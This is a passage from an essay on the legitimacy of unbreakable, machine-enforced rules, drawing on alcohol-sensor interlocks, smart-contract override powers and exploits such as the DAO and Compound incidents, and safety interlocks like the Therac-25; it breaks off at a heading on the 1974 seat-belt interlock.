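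It is a strong reason to stop theft more effectively, but a weaker one to make every rule unbreakable, because one justified breach can help many people besides the protester. Thousands of passengers benefited from the campaign that followed Parks's arrest. Lawmakers could reserve prevention for offences such as fraud, where it would do little to limit protest, though they would have to admit which rules people might one day have good reason to break.

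### Whether strict enforcement speeds repeal

In his 1869 inaugural address, President Ulysses S. Grant said he knew of no better way to get bad laws repealed than to enforce them strictly. If he was right, gaps in enforcement help bad laws survive. Anchoring Truths' *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement*, an essay by the lawyer Steven Foster, gives a modern version of this argument before rejecting perfect enforcement on other grounds. Foster imagines cameras on every corner that catch anyone going 1 mph over the limit. He predicts that drivers would complain so much that their representatives would raise the limit.

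The history of blasphemy laws gives this some support. Denmark did not repeal its law until 2017 and Canada until 2018, decades after Custers says enforcement stopped. Perhaps legislators would have acted sooner if the police had been arresting comedians, but those comedians would have suffered in the meantime.

A rough calculation shows how much faster repeal would have to be. Suppose strict enforcement of a bad law does a certain amount of harm each year, and loose enforcement does a fraction *e* of that harm. If the law lasts *T*<sub>strict</sub> years under strict enforcement and *T*<sub>loose</sub> years under loose enforcement, strictness does less harm in total only when

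$$T_{\text{strict}} < e\,T_{\text{loose}}$$

If loose enforcement does a tenth of the harm of strict enforcement each year and the law would otherwise last 30 years, strict enforcement has to bring repeal within three years to do less harm overall. For a law that officials have almost stopped enforcing, *e* is close to zero, so strict enforcement will hardly ever do less harm. It is more likely to do so when loose enforcement already does most of the harm, for example because people obey out of fear.

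Whether Grant's claim holds also depends on who suffers. Most adults drive, so a council has reason to listen to angry drivers. Alabama enforced segregation for decades against people it kept from voting, and their suffering did not lead its legislature to repeal the law. In the Dutch childcare affair, strict enforcement eventually exposed a bad rule, but only after it had ruined thousands of families.

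Even when voters are angry, they may turn against the enforcement instead of the rule. In 2018 the Iowa Senate voted to ban traffic cameras, not to raise speed limits. Custers reports an argument that drivers deserved "a sporting chance" of getting away with a violation. Chicago's council kept both its cameras and the 6 mph threshold in a 2022 vote, despite the number of tickets they had produced.

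The argument seems weaker still for machines that prevent a breach, because Grant's method depends on voters noticing the harm, and a machine can prevent every breach without making the harm conspicuous. Arrests and fines give people a grievance they can show to others. But a driver whose car will not go above 25 mph loses a few minutes a day, and a couple whom the registrar turns away may have only a refusal to show a journalist.

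### When people resist just laws

Gaps in enforcement also protect people who resist good laws. In 1954 the Supreme Court declared segregated public schools unconstitutional, but many Southern officials and white parents refused to accept the decision. Ten years later, only about 1% of Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. Prince Edward County, Virginia, closed its public schools for five years rather than integrate them. Many of these people were as sincere as Parks, but Rawls's conditions distinguish them from her because they were defending a violation of equal liberty.

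Whether perfect enforcement would have integrated the schools sooner depends on who would have controlled the machine and which law they would have chosen to enforce. Federal judges might have used it to speed integration, but local officials would more likely have used it to enforce segregation. Even a machine that admitted every child to the nearest school would not have stopped a county from closing that school. People who expect future laws to be mostly just, and courts to correct the rest, have less reason to want gaps in enforcement.

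### Evidence that would help

A useful study would compare similar places that have the same contested rule, only some of which have introduced machine enforcement. It would record how long the rule lasted, how many people challenged it, and how much harm it did. It would need to include good rules as well as bad ones, because a system that speeds the repeal of a foolish speed limit might also speed the repeal of a sensible one. It would also have to distinguish detecting violations from preventing them, because the two could have opposite effects on public anger.

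The existing evidence falls well short of this. Custers relies on an analogy and a few examples, and the case for faster repeal rests mainly on Grant's assertion and a hypothetical about speed cameras. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that social scientists have found nonviolent campaigns can be effective against dictatorships and colonial powers. Those findings do not show whether an ordinary rule gets corrected sooner when people can break it. Famous cases are also a biased sample, because we remember successes like Montgomery better than the many protests that changed nothing.

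Researchers could start with traffic enforcement, which is practical to study because cities have installed cameras at different times. They could check whether councils then raised their speed limits, removed the cameras or left both alone. Where cars have speed limiters, governments could publish how often drivers try to exceed each limit and whether anyone reviews the limits they try to exceed most. Researchers would learn little from this about a law like Alabama's, whose victims had no vote.

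## Whether a rule must be breakable to be legitimate

Most objections so far concern rules that are unjust, out of date or wrong for a particular case. Some critics object to unbreakable rules even when their content is just. To test that claim fairly, we need a rule that hardly anyone opposes. Suppose a legislature votes, after open debate, to require every new car to have an alcohol sensor that stops it from starting if the driver is over the legal limit. The question is whether the law against drink-driving loses some of its legitimacy once nobody can break it.

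### Rich's benefits and costs

In 2008 the American government and the car industry began to develop a sensor of this kind. It would measure alcohol from the driver's breath or skin without the driver having to blow into a tube. In 2013 Rich used the sensor as a test case for a general framework for judging impossibility structures.

His term covers only technology that the government requires, so a bank's own vault does not count. The technology must also apply to everyone, without a court first finding that a particular person is dangerous. The speed limiters that Virginia's judges order for convicted drivers are therefore ordinary crime control. A limiter required in every new car would be an impossibility structure, and it would need a different justification because most of the people it restrained would have done nothing wrong.

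The main benefit of the alcohol sensor is the harm it prevents. Crashes involving a drunk driver killed more than 10,000 people in the United States in 2009, almost a third of all road deaths. The state would also save much of the cost of policing drink-driving, for which officers made over 1.4 million arrests in 2010. People who would have driven drunk would avoid a conviction that can ruin them and their families. Police would no longer need checkpoints, which delay many sober drivers to find a few drunk ones and which critics say fall mostly on poor and minority neighbourhoods. Rich adds that when nobody commits an act, people may come to regard it as "not done".

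He weighs this against the loss of autonomy and privacy, the cost of the equipment, its errors, and the loss of justified lawbreaking in emergencies and protests. Some people will defeat the sensor or switch to other drugs. If the police stop looking for drunk drivers because so few remain, the most determined ones may escape punishment. As the sensor prevents more drink-driving, there are also fewer trials in which courts can publicly declare it wrong, so people learn less from the criminal law.

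Rich does not weigh the two sides against each other, but he calls drink-driving low-hanging fruit, because the crime requires a machine and is more or less defined by a measurement. Most crimes depend on what the offender knew or intended, or on other facts that no device can measure perfectly. A machine enforcing such a law must block some lawful acts, let through some crimes, or both. By this reasoning, strict-liability offences are better suited to machine enforcement, because the prosecution does not have to prove a guilty state of mind. Rich also suggests that the loss of moral teaching may matter less for acts that are wrong only because the law forbids them. These are reasons to expect fewer errors and smaller losses from enforcing such offences by machine, but they don't show that people have a weaker claim to be able to break strict-liability rules.

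Doing more good than harm would not be enough to make enforcement legitimate. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, a lecture on the power that software gives some people over others, Lazar (2024) argues that we must also ask how rulers exercise power and whether they have a right to it. His example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. Its rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures careful, but he thinks it lacks authority to govern because Facebook created it unilaterally.

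### The option to disobey

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller described law in *The Morality of Law* (1964) as "the enterprise of subjecting human conduct to the governance of rules". He thought this treats people as responsible agents who can understand and follow rules. Roger Brownsword, a British legal scholar, uses the term "technological management" for an alternative in which designers leave out or remove the forbidden option. For example, a sensor can stop a drunk driver from starting a car, instead of relying on him to obey a statute that forbids it.

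The argument from agency goes like this:

1. Legitimate law treats people as agents who can understand a rule and decide to follow it.
2. Nobody can decide to follow a rule that they are unable to break.
3. So a rule that works by making breaches impossible does not treat people as agents.

C: Such a rule is less legitimate than the same rule backed by penalties, even if its content is just.

The claim that a legitimate law must be possible to disobey is separate from Fuller's requirement that people be able to obey it, so it needs its own defence. Günther (2026) offers one in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*. He argues that citizens in a democracy should both make the law and be bound by it, and that they owe each other reasons in both roles. Legislators have to justify a law to those who live under it, and offenders have to answer for breaking it. Günther argues that people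 can hold each other responsible in this way only if they could have acted otherwise, and that this possibility distinguishes a person following a norm from a machine running a program.

In 2020 the German legal scholar Timo Rademacher asked whether we need a right to violate the law. Taken literally, such a right makes little sense, because a law that everyone has a right to violate is only advice. Rich notes that American courts recognise no right to commit crime, and Günther does not claim a right to deviate. But people can lack a right to do something and still have a complaint if somebody makes it impossible. A man has no right to lie to his sister, yet she would wrong him by fitting him with a device that stopped him from lying. Defenders of the agency argument need only claim that the state should leave people able to break the law, not that they have a right to break it.

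Ordinary locks show that some rules can be legitimate without being breakable. A bank vault stops everyone from taking the money, including customers who would never try, and nobody finds this insulting. If unbreakability by itself reduced legitimacy, a vault that nobody could break into would be in some way worse than an otherwise identical vault that a gifted burglar could open, and hardly anyone would believe that.

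The vault and the sensor differ in privacy and property more than in choice. A defender of the argument might say that the vault guards the bank's property on the bank's premises, while the sensor sits in the driver's own car and checks the driver's body. The defender might also say that the vault leaves a thief plenty of other things to steal, so the law against theft still applies to him as someone who can choose. But the sensor leaves drivers choices too, since, as Rich points out, people could still drive recklessly, or while impaired by other drugs, and courts could still punish them.

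The argument also leaves out the risk to other people. If the state keeps drink-driving possible so that sober drivers can choose to obey the law, pedestrians may be hit by drivers who choose not to. A pedestrian's claim to protection does not depend on what a driver would learn from being free to drive drunk. The device that stops lying probably seems so much worse than the alcohol sensor because most lies do little harm, and people need to be able to tell some of them.

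Rich's advice on setting the sensor fits the pedestrian's claim. He recommends a cut-off slightly below the legal limit, so that the sensor stops a few lawful drivers instead of letting a few drunk ones through. Criminal courts take the opposite approach, following the maxim that it is better to let ten guilty people go than to convict one innocent person. Rich can depart from that maxim because a wrongly stopped driver loses a journey, while a wrongly convicted defendant may spend years in prison. Stopping the lawful drivers near the cut-off is also easier to justify because they have been drinking too.

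People sometimes choose to give up an option. Günther mentions Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Being tied up did not make him less of an agent, because he had ordered it himself. A vote for alcohol sensors is partly like this, since many supporters will want one in their own cars. But the vote also binds everyone who opposed it, and they did not choose to give up the option.

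A weaker version of the agency argument is that people whose devices make them behave well may lose the ability to do so unaided, for lack of practice. The Canadian legal scholar Ian Kerr warned of such an "automation of virtue" in a 2010 essay on digital locks. Günther fears that people would also become worse at judging the rules themselves, but he cites no measurements to support this psychological prediction. A single device seems unlikely to have this effect, because a driver with an alcohol sensor still has to decide how much to drink, how to get home and how to behave on the road. The effect is more plausible if a machine makes most of these decisions.

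### Rules that people do not notice

The argument from visibility does not depend on anyone's wish to disobey:

1. People can dispute a rule only if they know that it exists and who made it.
2. A device can enforce a rule on people who know neither.

C: A rule built into a device can escape dispute, and its makers then do not have to answer for it.

Lazar explains why ordinary law mostly avoids this problem. A legislature that wants people to comply voluntarily has to tell them the rule. He calls this publicity an "accidental virtue" of law and compares it with insurance. While insurers cannot tell who will be unlucky, the lucky have to subsidise the unlucky, which is fairly just although nobody designed it that way. If genetic tests reveal who will fall ill, insurers can serve the lucky without that subsidy. Similarly, rulers who can make breaches impossible no longer need to publish the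 rule, so if we still want publicity, we have to insist on it.

Rich has a related concern that people may not realise an option has disappeared or, if they do, may not know that the government removed it. He also sees a danger in the idea that a prevented act is "not done". If the rule is trivial, the device may lead citizens to obey unimportant norms without thinking.

Walls and vaults pass this test easily, since anyone who sees one knows that somebody wants to keep people out. An alcohol sensor required by a public statute is nearly as plain, because a driver whose car does not start can find out why and whom to blame. The objection is therefore to concealment, which lawmakers can avoid, and it also applies to rules that people can break. A speed limit without signs would be unfair even though drivers could exceed it.

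Publicity becomes harder when each person has a different rule. Günther discusses the "microdirective", an idea from the law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett. In their example, a driver with twelve years' experience gets a speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. Drivers would know their own limits but not anyone else's, so they could not tell whether the state was treating them alike or whether they shared a grievance. Günther predicts a complete breakdown of solidarity among citizens. That seems exaggerated for speed limits, but nobody could put such a rule on a road sign. The state could publish the formula, but that would help only people able to check it.

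Publicizing a rule that nobody can break does not restore everything that is lost, because the rule still leads to no arrests or trials. This matters little if the rule is just, but we can be wrong about which rules are just.

### Enforcers who need nobody's cooperation

Zittrain observed that large-scale enforcement used to need many people, any of whom might refuse. Lazar extends the point to the people under the rule, whose compliance rulers have also needed. Together these points give an argument about power:

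1. Rulers who need many people to comply and to help are limited by what those people will accept.
2. Rulers who can make breaches impossible need far less compliance and help.
3. So they lose a limit on their power.

C: Unless something else limits them, their rule is less legitimate, however good the rules they now enforce.

Lazar's example is Mark Zuckerberg's decision to change Facebook's News Feed, the software that selects what users see, to reduce the spread of polarising political posts. A new law would have needed public preparation and much voluntary compliance, but Zuckerberg could change what billions of people saw without anyone's agreement. Someone can approve of the change and still object that one man was able to make it.

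A wall also works without the cooperation of the people it keeps out. But it does one thing in one place, and Lazar notes that walls are hard to move and that people can climb over or dig under them. Whoever controls software, by contrast, can easily change it for everyone or for one person.

One speed limiter might be set at the factory to a top speed of 90 mph, while another downloads the limit for each street from a central server. Both may enforce sensible limits today, but whoever runs the server could set the limit around a public square to zero on the morning of a demonstration, and no police officer would have to agree to close the roads. Drivers with the second limiter are subject to that power even if nobody ever uses it, so they have a reason to object even if there is nothing wrong with the current limits.

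The chance to resist is a stronger reason to keep rules breakable when courts, elections and outside inspectors do less to restrain the people who control the enforcement system. Lazar values it as a backstop in case rulers capture those institutions. He also suggests that people who could disobey but don't show at least a minimal endorsement of their rulers. Their obedience is weak evidence of endorsement, since many people obey out of habit or fear.

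Victims also complicate this argument, because a drunk driver has power over everyone on the road without their consent. Lazar accepts that good government protects people from each other as well as from their rulers, and he thinks software that shapes how people treat one another is sometimes morally necessary for this. A sensor reduces drivers' power over pedestrians, though it may increase the power of officials or carmakers over drivers. That increase is very small if the sensor is fixed.

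### Who sets the rule, and how many there are

In the examples that alarm people most, nobody can break the rules, the people subject to them had no say in making them, and the rules cover a large part of life. Changing one of these features at a time helps separate their effects.

Meta's virtual world, Horizons, stops users from moving their avatars into another avatar's personal space, so nobody can grope anyone there. If a council elected by the users debated and adopted the same boundary, the rule would be just as unbreakable, but nobody could complain that Meta had imposed it. If Meta instead removed the boundary and banned offenders, users could break the rule but could still complain that Meta had imposed it. The complaint about who made the rule is therefore separate from whether the rule can be broken, although an unbreakable rule leaves people fewer ways to act on that complaint.

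Rich excludes private locks from his framework partly because the state can impose a device on everybody, whereas some homeowners will always choose not to bar their windows. Lazar, by contrast, is more troubled by private companies, because no community has authorised them to govern. Both concerns apply to a company whose services are hard to avoid.

Lazar imagines Pre-Emptopolis, an online society where people spend most of their time. Its designers have made it impossible to break their norms, so nobody can steal, commit an assault or send a forbidden message. Brownsword thinks legal authority would be redundant there. Lazar agrees that nobody there would have a duty to obey, since people can have that duty only if they are able to disobey. But residents could still ask what gives the designers the right to decide what is possible. Lazar concludes that a right to govern should be matched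 with a duty not to resist the government, instead of a duty to obey it.

Pre-Emptopolis is frightening largely because its residents cannot organise against the designers unless the designers allow it. An alcohol sensor, by contrast, leaves people free to meet, publish and vote against it. This suggests that much of the objection to unbreakable rules is to having very many of them. Günther comes close to saying so when he calls personalised rules a matter of degree or scope, and admits that it would be hard to object publicly to the aim of using a chip in the car to prevent harm from speeding and drink-driving.

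Limiting the degree of machine enforcement is difficult, though, if legislators approve devices one at a time. Rich expects a successful alcohol sensor to make people less careful about the next proposal. Legislators could review each new mandate together with those already in force, or give every mandate an expiry date.

Real societies are still a long way from Pre-Emptopolis. Zsolt Ződi and Mátyás Bódig argued in 2025, with good reason, that code is not about to supersede law. Rich notes that some drivers will always get past the sensor, so drink-driving must remain a crime that courts can try. Lazar concedes that no software is perfectly secure and that old code is expensive to replace. But even if law survives in general, it can matter little in particular places, such as YouTube, where almost no copyright claims reach a court.

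### The case of a just, public and narrow rule

The alcohol sensor enforces a just rule, under a public statute, against one kind of act. The claim that a legitimate rule must be breakable fails here, as it does for the vault. Drivers who would have stayed sober lose almost nothing, and the others lose an option they had no right to use and that endangered other people.

The visibility argument also fails, as long as the limit is the same for everyone and drivers can find out why the car did not start. The argument would apply again if the carmaker or the police secretly added a second condition for starting the car, such as having no unpaid fines.

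The power argument still holds, but only for some designs. The sensor gives officials little more power than a wall does if it has no outside connection and mechanics can change its threshold only after the legislature changes the law. But if someone can alter it remotely, drivers have a legitimate objection even if the present limit is just, and only strong outside checks on that person can resolve it.

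Kerr's worry about lost practice also remains valid. The loss is small but grows with each new device, which gives legislators a reason to reserve unbreakable rules for acts whose victims have as strong a claim to protection as the victims of drunk drivers.

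## Smart contracts: how unchangeable code came to have overrides

Drivers have good reason to object to an alcohol sensor that somebody can alter remotely. People who wanted self-enforcing financial agreements worried similarly that banks, courts and business partners might change the terms, so they tried to write agreements that nobody could alter.

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a shared record of which many computers keep identical copies. Suppose two strangers bet on a football match. Each pays $100 into a contract that sends the $200 to the winner once an agreed data service reports the score. Every computer in the network runs the same code and records the same result. The loser cannot take his money back, and neither a judge nor the programmer can redirect it.

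ConsenSys Diligence's *Upgradeability Is a Bug* (2019) explains the appeal of unchangeable code with an investment offer from a stranger. A sensible person would refuse to hand over money on a promise, but she could accept without trusting the stranger if a smart contract held the money, because she could read the code and know that exactly this code would run. Enthusiasts turned "code is law", Lessig's description of how software constrains people, into a recommendation that code be the final authority.

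### The DAO theft and the frozen Parity wallets

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, the main blockchain for such programs. In 2016 it raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency, or roughly 14% of all ether then in existence. Its terms stated that if the code and any description of it differed, the code would prevail.

The code for withdrawals paid an investor first and reduced the investor's recorded balance afterwards. In June 2016 somebody exploited this order with a program that responded to each payment by requesting the same payment again before the balance changed. They moved about 3.6 million ether, worth over $60 million according to *The Myth of Immutability* (2025). Someone claiming to be the attacker argued in an anonymous letter that this was not theft because the code had allowed it. The fund's terms made that argument hard to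 rebut, though no investor had meant to agree to such withdrawals.

The money went into an account from which nobody could withdraw it for several weeks, so Ethereum's developers had time to propose a rescue. A blockchain's record stays fixed only while the people who run its computers use software that preserves it. If enough of them install different software, the record changes. In an informal ballot weighted by holdings, about 87% of the votes supported the rescue, but holders of only about 5% of all ether took part. In July 2016 most of the network switched to a version that returned the money to the investors. *Not so immutable* (Salehi, Clark and Mannan, 2022) describes how people who objected on principle kept running the old version. It survives as a separate blockchain, Ethereum Classic, on which the money was not returned.

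A second disaster, in November 2017, ended differently. Parity, a software company, made wallets that required several people's signatures to spend money, and nearly 600 of these wallets relied on one shared contract for the only code that could move their money. Nobody had claimed ownership of the contract until a user did so and then, apparently by accident, triggered its self-destruct function. This left over 500,000 ether, worth about $150 million, stuck in the wallets.

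Parity asked the network to restore the code, but about 55% of the ether voted in a 2018 ballot was against this, and no rescue followed. On equity alone, the wallet owners had at least as good a claim as the DAO's investors, since everybody knew whose money it was and returning it would have taken nothing from anyone. But their ether was only about 0.5% of the total, and more than half of that share belonged to one project with the same founder as Parity. Many people also feared another split. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that a rescue by mass agreement depends on how many people share the loss as well as who deserves help.

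### Contracts with replaceable code

Developers who do not want to depend on such a rescue usually put a proxy in front of the contract. Users deal with the proxy, which holds their money and the address of a second contract containing the rules. The code of both contracts is fixed, but an administrator can replace the address with that of a new contract. Users are then subject to the new contract's rules, perhaps without noticing.

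Developers then have to decide who may change the address and what other emergency powers to add. They often combine several of these arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who can act | How fast | What a thief or corrupt insider could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One administrator's key | Whoever has the key | Within minutes | Install code that takes all the money |
| Shared key | A set number of signers, such as any three of five | As soon as enough of them respond | The same, but only with that many keys |
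| Pause switch | Usually a few guardians | Within minutes | Stop the service and trap users' money, but not take it |
| Delay before changes | The same people as before, but more slowly | Typically days | Exploit a known flaw until the repair takes effect |
| Token-holder vote | Holders, in proportion to their tokens | Typically days | Buy or borrow enough tokens to win |
| Withdrawal route | Each user, for their own money | After a set waiting period | Little, unless an insider can first remove the route |

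A single key could replace the code of Bent Finance, an investment service. Someone used it to install code that moved tokens worth $12 million to their own account, then put clean code back to hide the theft. Salehi and colleagues could not tell whether the thief was an outside hacker or an insider. Of the 7,470 upgradeable systems they checked from 2020 and 2021, 48% had a single controlling key, and another 13% used known types of shared key. A shared key may offer less protection than it seems to, because one person can secretly hold all the signers' keys.

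Votes are also vulnerable because voting tokens can be bought or borrowed. In April 2022, a thief borrowed around a billion dollars, used it to win a vote at the Beanstalk project, passed a proposal that paid out the project's reserves, and repaid the loan, all in one transaction. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, list the episode at $182 million.

A withdrawal route protects users if the people who run a service disappear or start to cheat. Some faster networks settle their accounts on Ethereum through a contract called a bridge. If the operator ignores a user's withdrawal request for, say, a week, she can prove her balance to the bridge and collect the money herself. But Salehi and colleagues point out that anyone who can upgrade the bridge can in effect rewrite everything that depends on it. The route is therefore reliable only if the notice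 period for an upgrade is longer than the time users need to leave. With ten days' notice and a seven-day exit, they have three days to spot a malicious change.

Developers can also lose an override by accident. In *Proxy Hunting*, Bodell, Meisami and Duan (2023) describe a trading service whose developers upgraded its code but listed its stored data in the wrong order. When the owner closed a sale, the new code overwrote part of the owner's recorded address. Only the owner could upgrade the contract, and the owner's real address no longer matched the one on record.

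Estimates of how many contracts have replaceable code depend on what researchers count. Bodell and colleagues found 8,815 upgradeable proxies among 861,657 contracts with published source code on eight blockchains, or about 1%. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues, 2025) examined all 50.8 million contracts on Ethereum up to September 2022 and found that 14.2% were proxies. Of those proxies, 32.2% allowed upgrades, or about 4.6% of all contracts. Duplicate proxies probably explain part of the gap, since some services give every user a separate one.

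The money in these contracts also matters more than their share of the total, and the proxies that Bodell and colleagues found held over $3 billion. Most administrators rarely use their power to change the contracts, though. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) counted 830,387 upgradeable contracts on two blockchains, and only about 10% had ever changed.

The power to override a contract affects investors even if no one uses it. An investor who read the code to avoid trusting a stranger now has to trust whoever holds the keys to change it. She can still read the current code, but she also has to know who can replace it, whether they keep their keys secure, and whether they would warn her.

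### Nine days at Compound

Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, had guarded carefully against bad key-holders. It rewards users with a token called COMP, whose holders vote on changes to the code, and approved changes take effect only after a delay. According to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*, the company that built Compound wanted to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through and to give up control of the main decisions. As a result, any repair took at least seven days.

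On 29 September 2021 an update called Proposal 62, which had passed by 729,781 votes to none, changed how Compound divided rewards between lenders and borrowers. It contained a mistake that let some users claim far more COMP than they had earned. Two more characters of code would apparently have prevented the mistake, according to Stockhead's *‘Incredibly subtle’ Compound Finance coding flaw lets borrowers claim up to US$84m*. One user claimed 91,000 COMP, worth $27 million. Compound's guardians could pause some of its lending functions but not its rewards, and the founder, Robert Leshner, said that no administrator could stop the claims.

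Within hours somebody proposed switching rewards off until developers could repair the code. Voters approved the proposal, but its author cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other companies' software. Meanwhile, someone had triggered a routine transfer that put more COMP into the faulty contract, and four users took another $21.5 million, according to Forkast's *Bug bites DeFi protocol Compound again*. A proper repair took effect on 8 October, nine days after the mistake.

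Leshner resorted to asking people to return the tokens. He offered to let them keep 10% and threatened to report unreturned tokens to the tax authorities as income, a threat for which he later apologised. By mid-October, according to a Compound newsletter (2021), users had returned 163,000 COMP and still held about 200,000 that they should not have received. Users had therefore returned about 45% of the misallocated tokens that left the contract, and the code played no part in recovering them. Another 130,000 COMP had been at risk but stayed in the contract.

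Bodell and colleagues conclude that developers should always include either an emergency rollback or a way to pause the system until a repair is ready. For Compound, a switch that paused only rewards looks like the better choice. It could have stopped the losses within minutes, and anyone who stole control of it could only have delayed people's rewards.

Removing the delay would have been much more dangerous. The misallocated COMP, including the tokens that stayed in the contract, was worth roughly $160 million at that week's price, while users had $18.5 billion on deposit. The delay protected those deposits from a hostile upgrade. But a waiting period helps only if someone finds the problem before it ends, and no one found the mistake in Proposal 62 in time.

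### Freezes and reversals in 2025 and 2026

Operators of whole blockchains have also acquired emergency powers. Elem and Talmon cite a survey of 166 networks in which 16 could freeze funds and another 19 could add that ability with fairly small changes. After a theft in May 2025 from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui network, the network froze $162 million, and a vote with 90.9% of the stake in favour approved its recovery. That November, the Berachain network halted completely. In December, Gnosis Chain changed its software to deal with a $9.4 million loss, much as Ethereum had done in 2016, and the Flow network isolated 1,060 accounts.

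The Arbitrum network, which settles its accounts on Ethereum, used a more precise method in April 2026. Thieves had taken about $292 million from a project called Kelp DAO, and some of it was in an account on Arbitrum. According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council replaced the code of a contract that carries messages into the network, froze 30,766 ether (worth about $71 million), and restored the original code in a single step. Ellis (2026) reports in *Arbitrum Freezes $71M in ETH Linked to Kelp DAO Hack* that nine of the council's twelve members voted for the action, after what one of them described as countless hours of debate. Only a further decision by Arbitrum's token-holders can release the money.

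Advance notice would have let the thieves move the money first. The objection is that a council able to seize a thief's ether without consent can seize anyone's, and that a government can order it to. Issuers of individual tokens already have such powers. Elem and Talmon list a case in which World Liberty Financial blacklisted $107 million of its tokens belonging to the investor Justin Sun, who called the freeze unreasonable. They also warn that emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies, citing Israel's repeated renewal of a state of emergency declared in 1948.

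Their data on 705 thefts and other exploits help to explain why networks still want these powers. For large losses, the chance that an incident costs more than *x* falls roughly as

$$P(\text{loss}>x)\propto x^{-1.33}$$

Losses above $100 million are then about one twenty-first as common as losses above $10 million. Because a few disasters account for much of the damage, an override that works once in ten years may be worth having. But a rare abuse of the override could be just as costly, and past exploits are weak evidence of how often guardians will abuse their power. Freezing particular accounts or features contained losses at least as well as stopping a whole service or network, and was slightly faster in the typical case, which is a good reason for designers to keep emergency powers narrow.

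Some networks now try to block thefts before they happen. In January 2026 Linea adopted a system in which developers specify conditions that must never occur, such as a healthy loan becoming unsafe within a single transaction. Linea's operator simulates each transaction and drops any that would cause one of these conditions. Elem and Talmon say that this produces no false positives by construction. But as with a proof gate, a condition that is too broad will still block harmless transactions.

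### Contracts that nobody controls

Tornado Cash, a service on Ethereum, mixes many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot tell who paid whom. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. But its developers had permanently given up their power to change the mixing contracts. Some users sued the Treasury over the sanctions.

In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for users of Tornado Cash in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The statute lets the Treasury block "property". Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024) explains that the court did not think the Tornado Cash contracts qualified, because nobody can own them or exclude others from using them. The judges accepted that criminals may exploit the service. The Treasury lifted its sanctions in March 2025.

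BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* notes that the court's reasoning probably does not extend to the many services whose organisers keep some control. Developers therefore have a reason to destroy the key that lets them repair mistakes, because the government can treat a contract as property if they keep it. Without the key, the contract may fall outside this statute, but users who lose money through a bug will have nobody to turn to.

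European law, by contrast, requires smart contracts to be stoppable, but only if they carry out agreements to share data. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary, Article 36 of the EU's Data Act requires these contracts to have strong access controls, archived records and a safe way to stop or interrupt them, and to be consistent with the underlying agreement. A contract like those in *Van Loon* could not comply, because nobody can stop it.

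The European Commission proposed removing these requirements in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package. Frankfurt School (2026), a German business school, supports the deletion because it considers Article 36 unworkable. Lawyers disagree about what would be left. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the proposal would replace the requirements with a link to technical standards. In July 2026 the amendments to the Data Act were still under negotiation, and Article 36 remains law unless the EU adopts the change. Article 36 requires that somebody be able to stop the contract but does not specify who, so a company could comply by giving one employee the only key.

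## Why safety interlocks draw fewer objections

A microwave oven has an interlock, a device that blocks a dangerous act unless some condition holds. The oven will not run with its door open, and the interlock allows no exceptions and is hard for the owner to override. Yet hardly anyone wants to run a microwave with the door open, and people do not complain about the interlock as they do about copy protection.

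An interlock needs a condition it can sense, an act it can block and a safe state to default to. Switches in a microwave oven sense whether the door is shut and, if it is open, cut the power that makes the microwaves, which leaves the oven safely off. In a typical lift, the door locks have electrical contacts on a single circuit, so one open door breaks the circuit and stops the motor. It also cuts the current that holds the brake open, so springs clamp the brake shut. A power cut has the same effect.

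Like a safety interlock, a proof gate lets an act go ahead only if a check succeeds. But a lift's interlock just has to detect whether the door is shut, while a proof gate has to predict what the act will do.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a hospital machine that treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. Producing X-rays took a much stronger beam, so the right equipment had to be in the beam's path before the machine fired. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to check this. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, chose not to duplicate all of these safeguards in the new model and relied more on software.

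Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. The first patient told the technician he had burned her, and he replied that this was impossible. The company's safety analysis put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10<sup>−11</sup>, but it excluded programming errors on the assumption that testing had reduced them.

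The Therac-20's software had faults related to those in the Therac-25, but they injured nobody because the Therac-20 still had hardware interlocks. Nobody recognised these faults until after the Therac-25 accidents. The two machines offer a close comparison of related software with and without those interlocks.

In November 1985, after two overdoses, Canada's radiation regulator asked for more hardware interlocks on the Therac-25. Four more overdoses followed. In 1987 American regulators concluded that software alone could not make the machine safe, and the company added an interlock on the turntable that positioned the equipment and a circuit that shut off the beam after one dangerous pulse. Leveson and Turner advise engineers not to remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. An interlock is most useful when it does not share the main controller's faults. That independence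 is easy to lose, and Leveson notes in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

### Six features that might explain acceptance

Everyday interlocks have several things in common that might explain why people put up with them:

- The hazard is physical and nobody disputes it.
- A sensor can measure the condition directly.
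- The block is brief and affects one machine.
- It frustrates few legitimate purposes.
- The person it blocks is usually among those it protects.
- Stopping is safe.

Gavaghan's checklist for rules built into technology has more to do with legitimacy. He asks whether people can see the device at work, whether it allows for emergencies, whether it enforces a rule already adopted democratically, and whether it is more intrusive than ordinary enforcement. The bench armrests aimed at homeless people, for example, would do badly on visibility, even though few people object to them.

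A list drawn from ovens and lifts will naturally fit ovens and lifts. Devices that people resisted are a better test.

### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

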